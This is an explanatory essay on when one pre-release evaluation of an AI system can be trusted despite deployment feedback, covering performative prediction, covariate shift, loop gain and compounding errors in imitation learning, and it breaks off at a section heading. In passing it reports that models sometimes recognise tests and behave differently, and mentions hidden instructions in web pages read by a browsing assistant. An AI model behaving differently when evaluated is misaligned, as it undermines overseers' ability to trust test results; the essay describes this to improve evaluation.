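# When a single pre-release evaluation of an AI system is enough, given feedback from deployment

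## What a single test before release assumes

Evaluating an AI system means measuring what it can do, how it tends to behave, or how it affects people. Companies use the results to decide whether to release the system, customers to decide whether to buy it, and regulators to decide whether to allow it. Most evaluation happens before release, when the system has few users or none. Release can then change the conditions under which the results were valid. Once people have the system, they use it for different tasks, and some learn to get around it. Its decisions affect the outcomes later used to evaluate it, and developers may train the next version on its outputs. Engineers call these effects feedback, and the question is how much feedback there can be before a single evaluation no longer supports the decision based on it.

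*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* describes the usual sequence as a "linear model of AI deployment". Developers train a model, mostly on records of past cases, and assess it. Once they decide to deploy it, they freeze its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and hospitals use it in that state for as long as it stays in service. Periodic updates are possible, but the paper finds few examples in practice.

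The assessment is often modest. In clinical AI, according to *RISED* (2026), which proposes a broader framework, the dominant evidence before deployment is still a score on a held-out test set, a set of records that developers keep out of training and then use to check how well the model distinguishes patients who have a condition from those who don't. The equivalent for language models is the benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls benchmarking the de facto method of AI evaluation and notes that most benchmarks for generative models score one question and one answer at a time.

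A one-shot evaluation is a single assessment before release whose result people rely on without testing again. They infer, for example, that a system that made errors on 2% of test cases will make errors on about 2% of cases in use. This holds only if the system in use is the one the evaluators tested, the cases it meets resemble the test cases, and its surroundings keep behaving as they did during the test, or as the evaluators supposed they would.

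A single test assumes that the system is frozen, meaning that its parameters, tools and memory stay as they were in the test. This is the easiest of the assumptions to check, but even it can fail. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies continually update large commercial models and often replace old versions without notice, so a published score may belong to a model that is no longer in use. An assistant with locked parameters also stops being frozen when it gains a search tool or builds up notes about its user.

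A single test also makes an assumption about the input distribution, which is the mix of cases a system meets and how often each occurs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another but about 0.06 against the real queries. The paper concludes that a clean test result therefore provides no evidence about deployment without a "linking assumption", an extra premise that connects the two distributions. It acknowledges that prompts written as attacks could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what real attackers type.

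The mix of questions can also make a system look better than it is. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) studied software that retrieves pages to answer questions. A rule that returns the same five popular pages for every question scored 0.545 on questions from real users and 0.233 on synthetic ones, because the real questions were concentrated on a few pages.

A single test before release also makes assumptions about the system's surroundings, meaning the people, institutions and other software that act on what it produces. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) complains that these assumptions mostly go unstated. One is exogeneity, which assumes that the process generating the data does not depend on what the system does. Another is stationarity, which assumes that the data after release follow the same distribution as the data in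 training and testing. Exogeneity can hold while stationarity fails, because the world changes for many reasons unrelated to AI.

### How often to test, and whether the test reacts

How many times a test is run is a separate question from whether its inputs depend on what the system does. People often confuse the two, partly because of the word "static". *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, criticises conventional randomised trials for their static design and for being unable to accommodate algorithms that evolve. But doctors and patients in a working clinic can respond to the model during such a trial, so the cases it receives may change even though the protocol is fixed.

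It helps to use "static" only to describe a test's inputs. In a static test, evaluators fix the inputs in advance, and the inputs do not change in response to the system. In a dynamic test, later inputs depend on what the system has done. Control engineers and researchers on automated driving call static and dynamic tests open-loop and closed-loop, respectively. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) uses the same terms, taken from the mathematics of dynamical systems, where a loop is closed if an output returns as an input to some component. Repeated evaluation refers only to timing and means testing again after release, at intervals or when a stated event occurs.

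| | Static: inputs fixed in advance | Dynamic: later inputs depend on the system |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot: a single test before release | Developers score a diagnostic model once on held-out patient records | Testers attack a chatbot before launch and choose each prompt in light of its last answer |
| Repeated: testing again after release | A company runs the same set of difficult prompts at every new version | Hospitals run trials of a clinical model in daily use, and run them again as developers update it |

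The attack on the chatbot is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) discusses such dynamic probing alongside fixed, automated tests. A real case close to the repeated static cell is OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of user prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares results from these evaluations across successive GPT-5 models. Each run tests a new model, so the evaluations are repeated across a product line rather than on a single model.

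Repeating a test and making it dynamic, the two dimensions of the table, address different problems. A static test that a company reruns every month will catch a change in the model, but not a change in what users ask. A dynamic test before launch can account for reactions if the ones in the test resemble those in deployment.

Trivedi and colleagues formally define an evaluation as a pair (*D*, *μ*), where *D* is a distribution over courses of interaction and *μ* is a rule that turns the system's behaviour into a score. An evaluation is static if *D* is the same for every system π, however many tasks it includes. In a dynamic evaluation, the distribution depends on the system and is written *D*<sub>π</sub>. Their definition of a dynamic evaluation is narrower than the one in the table because it requires counterparties that adapt their strategies to the system. A test on a simulated computer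 whose files change when an agent edits them is dynamic by the table's definition but not by theirs.

### Deployment feedback and outside drift

Deployment feedback is a change in a system's inputs, surroundings or parameters that its own deployment causes. Outside drift is a change in inputs or surroundings that would have happened anyway. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives a hospital example of each. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whether or not the hospital installs any software, while a tool that sorts patients by urgency may itself change when and how they arrive. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) adds holidays, logistics disruptions and service outages as outside causes, and warns that their effects can look like faults inside the system.

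Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write both kinds of change into one equation. At time *t*, after the release of a model θ, the data follow the distribution

*D*<sub>t</sub>(θ) = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>) *D*(θ) + α<sub>t</sub> *P*<sub>t</sub>.

*D*(θ) is the population's response to the model, *P*<sub>t</sub> is the outside part, which doesn't depend on the model, and α<sub>t</sub>, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the outside part. Changing the model θ changes only *D*(θ). A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces, which matters later for judging how strong the feedback is. The equation makes the simplifying assumption that the response *D*(θ) stays the same over time, although an older population might well respond to a triage tool differently from a younger one.

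Only deployment feedback depends on the release decision. A hospital that declines the triage tool will still get older patients, but the tool won't change its pattern of arrivals. Outside drift can make a test result stale, even for a system that affects no one, but it happens whether or not the hospital adopts the tool. Past records, including those from an earlier system, can show how demand moves with the seasons. No record shows how people respond to a system they don't yet have, though experience with similar systems may help. Trivedi and colleagues call the effect of operating at scale among people who know about the system "unobservable by construction".

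After release, it can be hard to separate changes caused by a system's use from changes that would have happened anyway. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months while their architecture, features, thresholds and intended use stayed the same, and attributed the changes in their behaviour to operating conditions. This suggests that the models were not the cause, but it doesn't show whether the patients had changed or the staff had got used to the software. Settling that would take a comparison with similar hospitals that never installed the software.

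### The same assistant with harder questions

An invented example shows how a correct test can mislead. Suppose an assistant errs on 1% of easy questions and 11% of hard ones. The evaluators test it on a set in which 10% of the questions are hard, so its error rate is

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 11% = 2%.

The company releases it. Users find that it copes well with routine work and begin to bring it harder work, until hard questions make up 40% of the total. Now the rate is

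0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 11% = 5%.

The assistant has not changed, but its errors rose from 20 to 50 per thousand questions, and 44 of those 50 are now on hard questions. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of cases changes while the relation between each kind of case and its outcome stays the same.

The evaluators could have partly protected themselves by reporting the two error rates separately. The overall rate is 1% plus a tenth of the share of questions that are hard, so anyone who wanted errors below 3% could have worked out that the assistant meets that standard only while fewer than 20% of questions are hard. The separate rates can't be used to predict the future share of hard questions, because that depends on how users respond to the release. They would also go out of date if the hard questions became harder.

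If the share of hard questions had risen because of an examination season, the arithmetic would be the same, but the cause would be outside drift. An error rate of 5% doesn't by itself make the release a mistake, although the company would still have been wrong to promise 2%. If users had been getting 20% of the hard questions wrong on their own, they are better off with an assistant that gets 11% of them wrong.

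### How the effects of a release come back

The effects of deployment can feed back to a system in four ways. The state of the task changes when an agent, a system that takes a series of actions, edits a file and then has to work from the edited version. People's behaviour changes when, in an example from Pagan and colleagues, non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant that understands them badly. Outcomes and records change when a lender charges an applicant with a high risk score a higher rate, which makes default more likely. The system itself changes when developers retrain a hiring model on data about the candidates it helped to select, but not those the firm rejected.

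Which of these routes matters more depends on the kind of system. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) contrasts classifiers and credit models, which map an input to an output and leave the next step to a person, with agents built on language models, whose actions depend on the state of their environment. An agent can affect its own inputs within minutes, while a credit model's outputs may not affect its inputs until a loan falls due.

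Many consequences of a release never feed back into the system. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish first-order effects, the immediate outputs of a system, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of its use, and third-order effects, the broader changes in society. Benchmarks measure first-order effects, such as how often a system's answers are accurate. Finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of work requires programme evaluation, the kind of study that governments use to judge a policy.

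A later effect becomes deployment feedback only when it changes the system's inputs or the system itself. Trivedi and colleagues describe a scenario in which radiologists lose skill because they rely on a diagnostic system. That loss is a second-order effect that is serious for patients even if the system's inputs don't change. It becomes feedback once the same radiologists confirm the system's suggestions and the system learns from their confirmations.

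### Who finds these tests too narrow, and what they are good for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-deployment results and real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers in real use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) calls benchmark success a weak proxy for the human outcomes that deployment is meant to improve. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, list three faults in the usual tests: they cover too few uses, they use a deliberately skewed selection of prompts, and models sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently.

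Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, object to testing models apart from the components around them. In their example, a worker tells a company's support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines, a separate classifier flags a crisis, a language model replies as if to a crisis, and the worker ends up with a formal report on file. Testing each part separately could easily miss this.

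Only some of these complaints concern feedback. A developer can fix narrow coverage by collecting better prompts, and can test the whole chatbot instead of its parts. But even a perfect sample of last month's questions would not include the questions people will ask because of the release.

These critics can all accept that the tests are useful. Benchmarks let evaluators compare systems on the same tasks. Williams and colleagues still regard traditional evaluations as crucial for stress-testing and for rare, severe failures, which a sample of ordinary traffic may never contain. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) accepts that testing before deployment identifies certain classes of failure, but argues that it cannot fully anticipate behaviour in complex surroundings. Reuel and colleagues observe that tests of behaviour give only a lower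 bound on a model's potential for harm, because testers may have missed some failures. That bound is still useful. If testers get a model to write working instructions for a weapon, they have shown that it can, and this remains true even if users later ask for different things, whereas an error rate of 2% depends on the questions asked.

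## How strong feedback must be before a single test misleads

In the example of the assistant, the error rate rose from 2% to 5% because hard questions grew from 10% to 40% of the total. If that share had grown only to 12%, the error rate would have been 2.2%, and the test would have been good enough for most purposes. Because the size of the feedback effect matters, deciding whether one test is enough requires estimating how far a release moves the data and how much that movement changes the result.

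Performative prediction is the main theory for working out how strong feedback must be before a single test misleads. It deals with predictions that change the data or outcomes people later use to judge them. A traffic forecast does this when drivers avoid a road because it predicts a jam there. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) set out the theory mathematically in *Performative Prediction*.

### Measuring how far the data move

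Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let it depend on the model. Their distribution map assigns to a model with parameters θ the data *D*(θ) that follow its release, and the model's performative risk is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(θ).

Here ℓ is the loss, which is larger when the model does worse on a case. Since θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its predictions and the cases it receives. A static test before release instead measures the loss of θ on data collected when an earlier model, or no model, was in use.

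The theory compares the two sets of data using the earth mover's distance. If two distributions are piles of earth, this is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. If 3% of loan applicants each raise their reported income by two units and nothing else changes, the distance is at most 0.06. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if two models whose parameters differ by *d* always produce data at most ε*d* apart. The sensitivity ε therefore measures how strongly the world reacts to a change in the model. Assuming that ε is finite rules out cases where a tiny change to the model causes a sudden jump in the data.

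### A model that stays as it was

Suppose developers release a model and never change it. Pair each case in the test data with a case in the data after release, choosing the pairs so that the average distance within them is as small as possible. That average is the earth mover's distance. If the loss changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance, the losses within a pair differ by at most *L* times the distance between its members, and averaging over all the pairs gives

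| tested loss − deployed loss | ≤ *L* × (distance the data move).

This requires a limit on how far people's responses move the data, but no assumption about how they respond. For the assistant, a change from an easy question to a hard one counts as one unit. Each change raises the chance of an error by 10 percentage points, so *L* is 0.10. The release moved 30% of the questions from easy to hard, and 0.10 × 0.30 is 3 percentage points, exactly the rise from 2% to 5%.

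The inequality also shows how many questions can move from easy to hard before the decision changes. The assistant meets a standard of 3% only if less than a tenth of the questions move, but it meets a standard of 10% even if up to 80% of them do. So whether feedback is "too strong" depends on how far the test result is from the point at which the decision would change.

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves a version of the inequality for conformal prediction. This method returns a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Developers calibrate it on data collected before deployment. If deployment changes the distribution of the data, the probability that the set contains the right answer falls by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions,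 which is the largest change in the probability of any event.

Their lending example shows one way to estimate that distance. A bank changes the credit score it requires for a loan, and getting a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying by an amount λ. Only applicants between the old cut-off and the new one are affected. If they make up 10% of applicants and λ is 0.1, the data move by at most 0.01, so a 90% guarantee falls to no lower than 89%. The bank needs a good estimate of λ, but not a full model of applicants' behavior.

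### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the theory with a biased coin. Each case has a feature *X*, either +1 or −1, and an outcome *Y* that is 1 with probability 1/2 + μ*X* + εθ*X* and 0 otherwise. The model predicts 1/2 + θ*X*, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The coin's bias would be μ without the prediction, which adds εθ.

If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, then before release *Y* is 1 in 70% of cases with *X* = +1 and in 30% of cases with *X* = −1. The best model is θ = 0.2, which predicts exactly those rates. Its loss is 0.210 because individual outcomes are still random. After release, the prediction moves the rates to 74% and 26%. The model still predicts 70% and 30%, so it is now slightly wrong, but its loss falls to 0.194 because the outcomes are more one-sided. If ε is −0.2 instead, the prediction moves the rates to 66% and 34%, and the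 loss rises to 0.226.

The test is off by 0.016 in both cases. This is the largest error the inequality allows, because changing one outcome changes the loss by 0.4 and the release changes 4% of outcomes (0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016).

Feedback that causes an error of only 0.016 can still lead a developer to choose the wrong model. With ε = 0.2, the model with the lowest performative risk is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. On pre-release data its loss is 0.228, higher than that of θ = 0.2, so a developer comparing the two would reject it. After release, its loss would be 0.183, compared with 0.194 for θ = 0.2.

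### A model that developers retrain

When a model's performance changes after release, developers often retrain it on the new data. The new version moves the data again, and they retrain again. In the coin example, each round replaces θ with μ + εθ:

| Model | θ | Loss on data from before its release | Loss after its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.200 | 0.2100 | 0.1940 |
| Second | 0.240 | 0.1924 | 0.1886 |
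| Third | 0.248 | 0.1885 | 0.1877 |
| Where retraining settles | 0.250 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Perdomo and colleagues call the last model performatively stable because it is already the best model for the data it produces, so retraining returns it unchanged. The test's error falls from 0.016 for the first model to less than 0.001 for the third and zero for the stable one. A single test is therefore much more useful at the end of retraining than at the beginning.

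Retraining doesn't always settle, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if ε < γ/β. Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. A model at distance *d* from the best one has an average loss at least γ*d*²/2 higher. β limits how quickly the gradient, the slope that training follows downhill, changes when a data point moves.

The proof tracks how one round of retraining changes the difference between two models. If the models are *d* apart, their data are at most ε*d* apart. Moving the data that far changes the gradient by at most βε*d*. If the loss has curvature γ, its minimum then moves by at most βε*d*/γ, so each round multiplies the difference by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point. For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2, and the distance from 0.25 shrinks from 0.05 to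 0.01 to 0.002.

The stable model is usually not the optimal one, which is the model with the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two are at most 2*L*<sub>z</sub>ε/γ apart, where *L*<sub>z</sub> is the largest value of *L* for any model under consideration. For the coin this bound is 0.4, which is not much help because θ can only lie between 0 and 1. The actual gap, between 0.25 and 0.333, is 0.083.

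In other cases the bound is no help. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, performative risk is −0.25θ² and each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. A developer who starts at θ = 1 sees the risk rise from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and approach 0, the worst possible value. In this construction, the stable model is the worst one whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which retraining still converges. A developer who sees retraining converge therefore still doesn't know whether the resulting model has low performative risk.

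The other assumptions matter too. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' counterexamples, the loss is linear and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. In another, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, so no prediction matches the outcome it produces and no stable model exists.

Neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI, violate the curvature assumption because their loss is not convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by measuring how the data change with a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which is more natural because people react to a model's outputs. But they need a stricter measure of distance, the χ² divergence, which requires the data before and after release to contain the same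 kinds of case, so their theorem does not cover a release that brings in an entirely new use.

Retraining works under a looser condition when some of the data don't depend on the model. Lee and Zrnic show that if these data make up a fraction α of the total, the sensitivity ε only has to be below γ/((1 − α)β), so the limit doubles when half the data come from outside. However, the stable model then moves as the outside data change, and retraining falls behind if it moves quickly.

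### Loop gain

Control engineers use the same arithmetic for feedback in machines. The loop gain *k* is the fraction of a change that comes back after one trip round the loop. A change of 1 returns as *k*, then as *k*², and so on, and if *k* is between −1 and 1 the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

A gain of 0.2 multiplies the first change by 1.25, a gain of 0.5 by 2 and a gain of 0.9 by 10. The coin has a gain of 0.2, so retraining turns the first model's 0.2 into 0.25. When the gain is negative, each return partly cancels the one before, so the total is smaller than the first change.

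The factor εβ/γ is an upper bound on the loop gain of retraining. It is the product of ε, which limits how much the data change when the model changes, and β/γ, which limits how much the retrained model changes when the data change. Similarly, the small-gain theorem in control theory states that two stable systems connected in a loop remain stable if the product of their gains is below 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some loops with larger gains are also stable.

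The formula also implies that an evaluator needs a more precise estimate of the gain as it approaches 1. If the gain is estimated at about 0.2 but is really 0.25, the multiplier is 1.33 instead of 1.25. Few decisions would depend on that difference, so a rough guess is enough when feedback is this weak. If the gain is estimated at 0.9 but is really 0.95, the multiplier is 20 instead of 10, so even a careful estimate may be useless. Freezing the model stops the retraining loop and leaves only the first change, which may still be large.

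Mahrous and Di Pietro find a similar threshold when they ask how much data is needed to guarantee coverage at the stable point. They measure sensitivity in total variation, and the data needed grow in proportion to 1/(1 − sensitivity)². That is about 4 times as much data as with no feedback at a sensitivity of 0.5, and about 100 times as much at 0.9. At a sensitivity of 1 or above, no method can guarantee useful prediction sets in every environment.

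The proof uses two environments. In one, the rate of positive outcomes is always slightly above the model's prediction, say by one percentage point, and in the other it is always slightly below. Any single deployment produces almost the same data in both, but with repeated retraining the first ends at 99% positive outcomes and the second at 1%. The result concerns the worst environment, so a particular system with a sensitivity above 1 could still be predictable, but its developers would need a reason beyond a finite sample of data to believe that it is.

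### Lower loss and worse results

A company might report the fall in the coin's loss after release as an improvement, even if outcomes got worse for some people. If *Y* = 1 means that a borrower defaults, the default rate among borrowers with *X* = +1 rose from 70% to 74%, and the model's loss fell partly because their defaults became easier to predict. The model with the lowest performative risk raises that rate to 77%. Borrowers with *X* = −1 default less often, so the overall effect depends on how many people are in each group and how much harm a default does. The loss contains no information about either, and predictions could be perfect even if a system drove every borrower into default.

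*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes learning from steering. A firm learns when it fits a model to people as they are, and steers when it chooses a model that moves people towards behaviour it can predict or profit from. A video platform could forecast watch time more accurately by understanding its viewers better, or by recommending addictive videos that make them watch more predictably.

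They define a firm's performative power, *P*, as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause through any action open to it. Steering can lower the firm's loss by at most 4*L*<sub>z</sub>*P*. Performative power also limits the error of a one-shot evaluation. By the pairing argument above, if *P* measures change from people's present state, any model the firm could release will have a deployed loss within *L*<sub>z</sub>*P* of its loss on present data.

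Hardt and colleagues propose estimating *P* without a full account of the market, using studies of how much more often people click on whatever appears in the top position of a page. Since the platform could swap the top two items for everyone, the effect of position gives a lower bound on *P*, provided that what one viewer sees doesn't alter what another does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, in a survey also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), suggest using *P* to predict whether a platform could bring about a given change and to work out afterwards what its conduct did. For evaluation, a lower bound can show that the data are easy to move and that a test needs a wide margin, but relying on a single test requires an upper bound, which is harder to get. *P* can be very small in theory, and in one simplified market that Hardt and colleagues model, competition between two firms reduces it to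 zero.

### Testing for the worst case

All of this requires some idea of how far the data will shift. An evaluator could try to avoid needing this by testing the worst case. If every question is either easy or hard, and the assistant errs on 11% of the hard ones, its error rate can't exceed 11%, whatever users ask. A decision that is acceptable at 11% therefore doesn't depend on the feedback.

The argument is valid when evaluators can list the kinds of input the system could receive and measure each one. They can't do this for a language model that accepts any text, and someone else may write a better attack than any they tried. New tools also add to the possible inputs. An assistant that gains a web browser reads pages written by strangers, and some of those pages may contain hidden instructions. A new use can also bring in a third kind of question, such as requests for legal advice in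 a language absent from the test, which the system gets wrong 30% of the time. The 11% limit was correct only for the kinds of input the evaluators had considered.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers a more modest worst case, the highest loss on any data within a fixed distance of the original population. It estimates that distance from a pilot. For example, a routing company that tries its app on drivers in San Francisco can count how many change their route because of the app and use that share to estimate how many would do so across the whole Bay Area. The worst possibility is that drivers in the pilot trust the predictions and make them come true, while other drivers distrust them and make them false. The model would then look good in the pilot but fail for everyone else.

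German labour-market records illustrate the bound. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, 1,816 changed in at least one recorded feature within two weeks. Based on these figures, with 95% confidence, the model's loss on the wider population exceeds its loss on the data used to fit it by at most 0.3. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of that, and people's responses for the other 0.29. A model that gave everyone a 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a loss of 0.69, so an allowance of 0.3 could hide much of the difference between a useful model and a worthless one. The calculation is only an illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions. The share of the population in the pilot also matters, because a side street that can carry a few hundred drivers would be blocked if a whole city used it.

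### Testing for what a system cannot do

Another argument for relying on a single test is that it can show a system lacks a capability. If a model can't design a working computer virus, no change in users' requests will make it produce one. An inability therefore seems to be a property of the model itself, unlike an error rate, which also depends on what users ask for.

A model may fail a test even though it is capable of the task. Suppose a model succeeds at some dangerous task once in every 100 independent attempts. Testers who try 20 times have an 82% chance of seeing no success, while users who try 500 times, and can recognise a success, have a better than 99% chance of getting one. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the testers would need 299 failures in a row, and even then the result would apply only to the way they prompted the model. Someone may later find that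 worked examples, or instructions to proceed in smaller steps, raise the rate tenfold.

Tools can supply the missing ability without changing the model's parameters. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations will stop making them once it can run code. New uses matter because testers usually ask a model to complete a whole task on its own. A model that fails the whole task may still be good at the one step an expert needs help with.

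If a model fails at a task in testing, that result, unlike a success, needs a supporting argument before anyone can rely on it after release. The argument is strongest when the system's design makes the task impossible, as with a credit model that outputs one number between 0 and 1 and so can't write a virus. For a general-purpose model, testers can provide better tools, more attempts and more expert help than users will have. If the model still fails by a wide margin, the conclusion that it can't do the task may still hold after some improvement in prompting, but only while users' tools remain weaker than those in the test.

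### Nobody knows the distribution map before release

The most obvious objection to this theory is that evaluators don't know *D*(θ), which Perdomo and colleagues generally treat as unknown to whoever deploys the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes two ways of obtaining it. Researchers can deploy several models and record the data each produces, or assume a mathematical form for the response. If they deploy models, they can't finish the evaluation before release. Assuming a form allows them to test before release, but their conclusions are only as reliable as the assumption.

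Miller and colleagues combine the two by fitting a model of how the population responds, then choosing the predictor that does best under that model. When the response has a simple form, such as a shift in proportion to θ, this takes far less data than trying predictors one after another.

To judge whether a test is good enough, evaluators need only an upper limit on how far the data will shift, not the whole map. A rough limit sometimes works, as it does for the bank that knows how many applicants lie between its old and new cut-offs. But a limit taken from earlier systems holds only if people respond to the new system in a similar way.

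A more radical reply is to do without the map. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) studies predictions of which members of a professional network will form connections. Its algorithm makes predictions one at a time and guarantees a limit on the average discrepancy between predictions and outcomes, for a chosen family of statistical checks. After *T* predictions, that limit is proportional to 1/√*T*, so making a hundred times as many predictions reduces it tenfold. The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows the whole history chooses the outcomes. It depends on using each outcome to make later predictions, so this reply to the objection gives up both the frozen system and the single test.

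### Slow responses and memory

The original theory also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever anyone deploys it. Real populations have habits and take time to react. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), Brown, Hod and Kalemaj therefore let the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the model:

*d*<sub>t</sub> = Tr(*d*<sub>t−1</sub>, θ<sub>t</sub>),

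where Tr is a fixed but unknown rule for how the population changes. In one of their examples, several groups respond at different delays, so the data at any moment are a mixture of responses to past models.

A pilot can mislead when the data change slowly in response to deployment. Suppose the share of hard questions put to the assistant will eventually rise from 10% to 40%, but closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month. After three months the share is 18% and the error rate is 2.8%, so a company with a limit of 3% would conclude that the assistant had passed. The error rate crosses the limit in the fourth month and reaches 4.2% by the end of the first year. The inequality for frozen models still holds, but the relevant distance is the total eventual shift in the data, and only about a quarter of that shift happens in the first three months.

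Memory can also add to the gain when developers retrain a model. Rodemann and colleagues include it in their bounds, where the repeated effect of feedback depends on ε(1 + *L*<sub>a</sub>), and *L*<sub>a</sub> measures how much a refitted model changes when its data change. If ε(1 + *L*<sub>a</sub>) is below 1, the effect stays limited however often developers retrain. At 1 the effect grows steadily with each round, and above 1 it grows exponentially. For the coin *L*<sub>a</sub> is 1, so a sensitivity ε of 0.2 gives a factor of 0.4, compared with 0.2 in the theory without memory. This raises the ceiling on the multiplier from 1.25 to 1.67.

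Recent work has tried to weaken the assumptions about memory or to find cases simple enough to measure. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives stability results that hold however the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, as listeners' tastes might depend on years of music recommendations. These results help someone who keeps retraining, but an evaluator can't predict from stability alone what the loss will be a year after release. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) instead assumes that only the mix of user groups changes, in response to how accurate the model is for each group. An evaluator can measure those accuracies before release. How quickly people leave a system that serves them badly remains unknown, though a company may have records of that from its earlier products.

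## Errors that carry forward within one task

The fastest feedback loop runs inside a single task. When a self-driving car drifts towards the kerb, its next camera image shows the road from its new position. This loop takes seconds, so evaluators can run it many times before release if they use a dynamic test.

### How one mistake can spoil the rest of a task

In imitation learning, developers train a system to copy an expert, for example by giving it recordings of a human driver. They can test it on situations from the recordings and count how often it picks a different action from the expert's. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that a system with a low count can still perform badly when it carries out the task itself. The recordings contain only situations the expert got into, so after one mistake the system may face a situation unlike any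 in them, where it is likely to make another.

Suppose the system has an error rate of ε = 0.1% in the situations the expert encounters, and a task takes *T* = 100 steps. (This ε is unrelated to the sensitivity ε of performative prediction.) If each mistake adds one unit of loss and changes nothing else, the expected loss per task is *T*ε, or 0.1.

Now suppose that the system never recovers, and that every step from the first mistake onwards costs one unit. A mistake at step 1 costs 100 units, a mistake at step 2 costs 99, and so on. For the first mistake to come at step *t*, the system must get *t* − 1 steps right and the next one wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)<sup>*t*−1</sup>. As Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, the expected cost is then

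*T*ε + (*T* − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)<sup>*T*−1</sup>.

This sum has *T* terms, none larger than *T*ε, so it can't exceed *T*²ε, which is 10, and its exact value is about 4.9. The system completes 90% of tasks without a mistake, and in the rest it first goes wrong about halfway through on average. The sum is still about 49 times higher than it would be if mistakes had no further effect, although the test score is 0.1% in both cases.

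The average loss can reach the full 10 if the mistakes all come at the first step. An error rate of 0.1% is an average over all 100 steps, so it also describes a system that errs 10% of the time at step 1 and never again on the expert's path. If that system can't recover, it loses 100 units in one task out of ten. If all the mistakes came at the last step instead, the average loss would be only 0.1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. Because the bound grows with the square of *T*, doubling the length of a task can quadruple the loss from the same error rate.

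The growth is slower when mistakes are recoverable. Suppose evaluators measure the error rate in situations that the system itself reaches, and a single mistake adds at most *u* to the cost of the task if the expert takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues prove that the system's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most *uT*ε. If a driver can correct a bad turn of the wheel at a cost of 5 units, the limit in the example is 0.5. If a mistake ruins the whole task, *u* can be as large as *T* and the limit is 10 again. A low error rate is therefore stronger evidence that an agent will perform well over a whole task when a person can undo its edits than when it can delete the only copy of a database.

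Developers can also train the system on its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues run it, ask the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. This method beat earlier ones on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. But Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the hardest problems the error grows with *T*² even when the expert is available throughout training, because the system has no expert answers for situations it has never visited. With exact information about how each action changes the situation, such as from a perfect simulator, they can reduce the growth to *T*<sup>1.5</sup> when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation.

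### Driving tests with and without reactions

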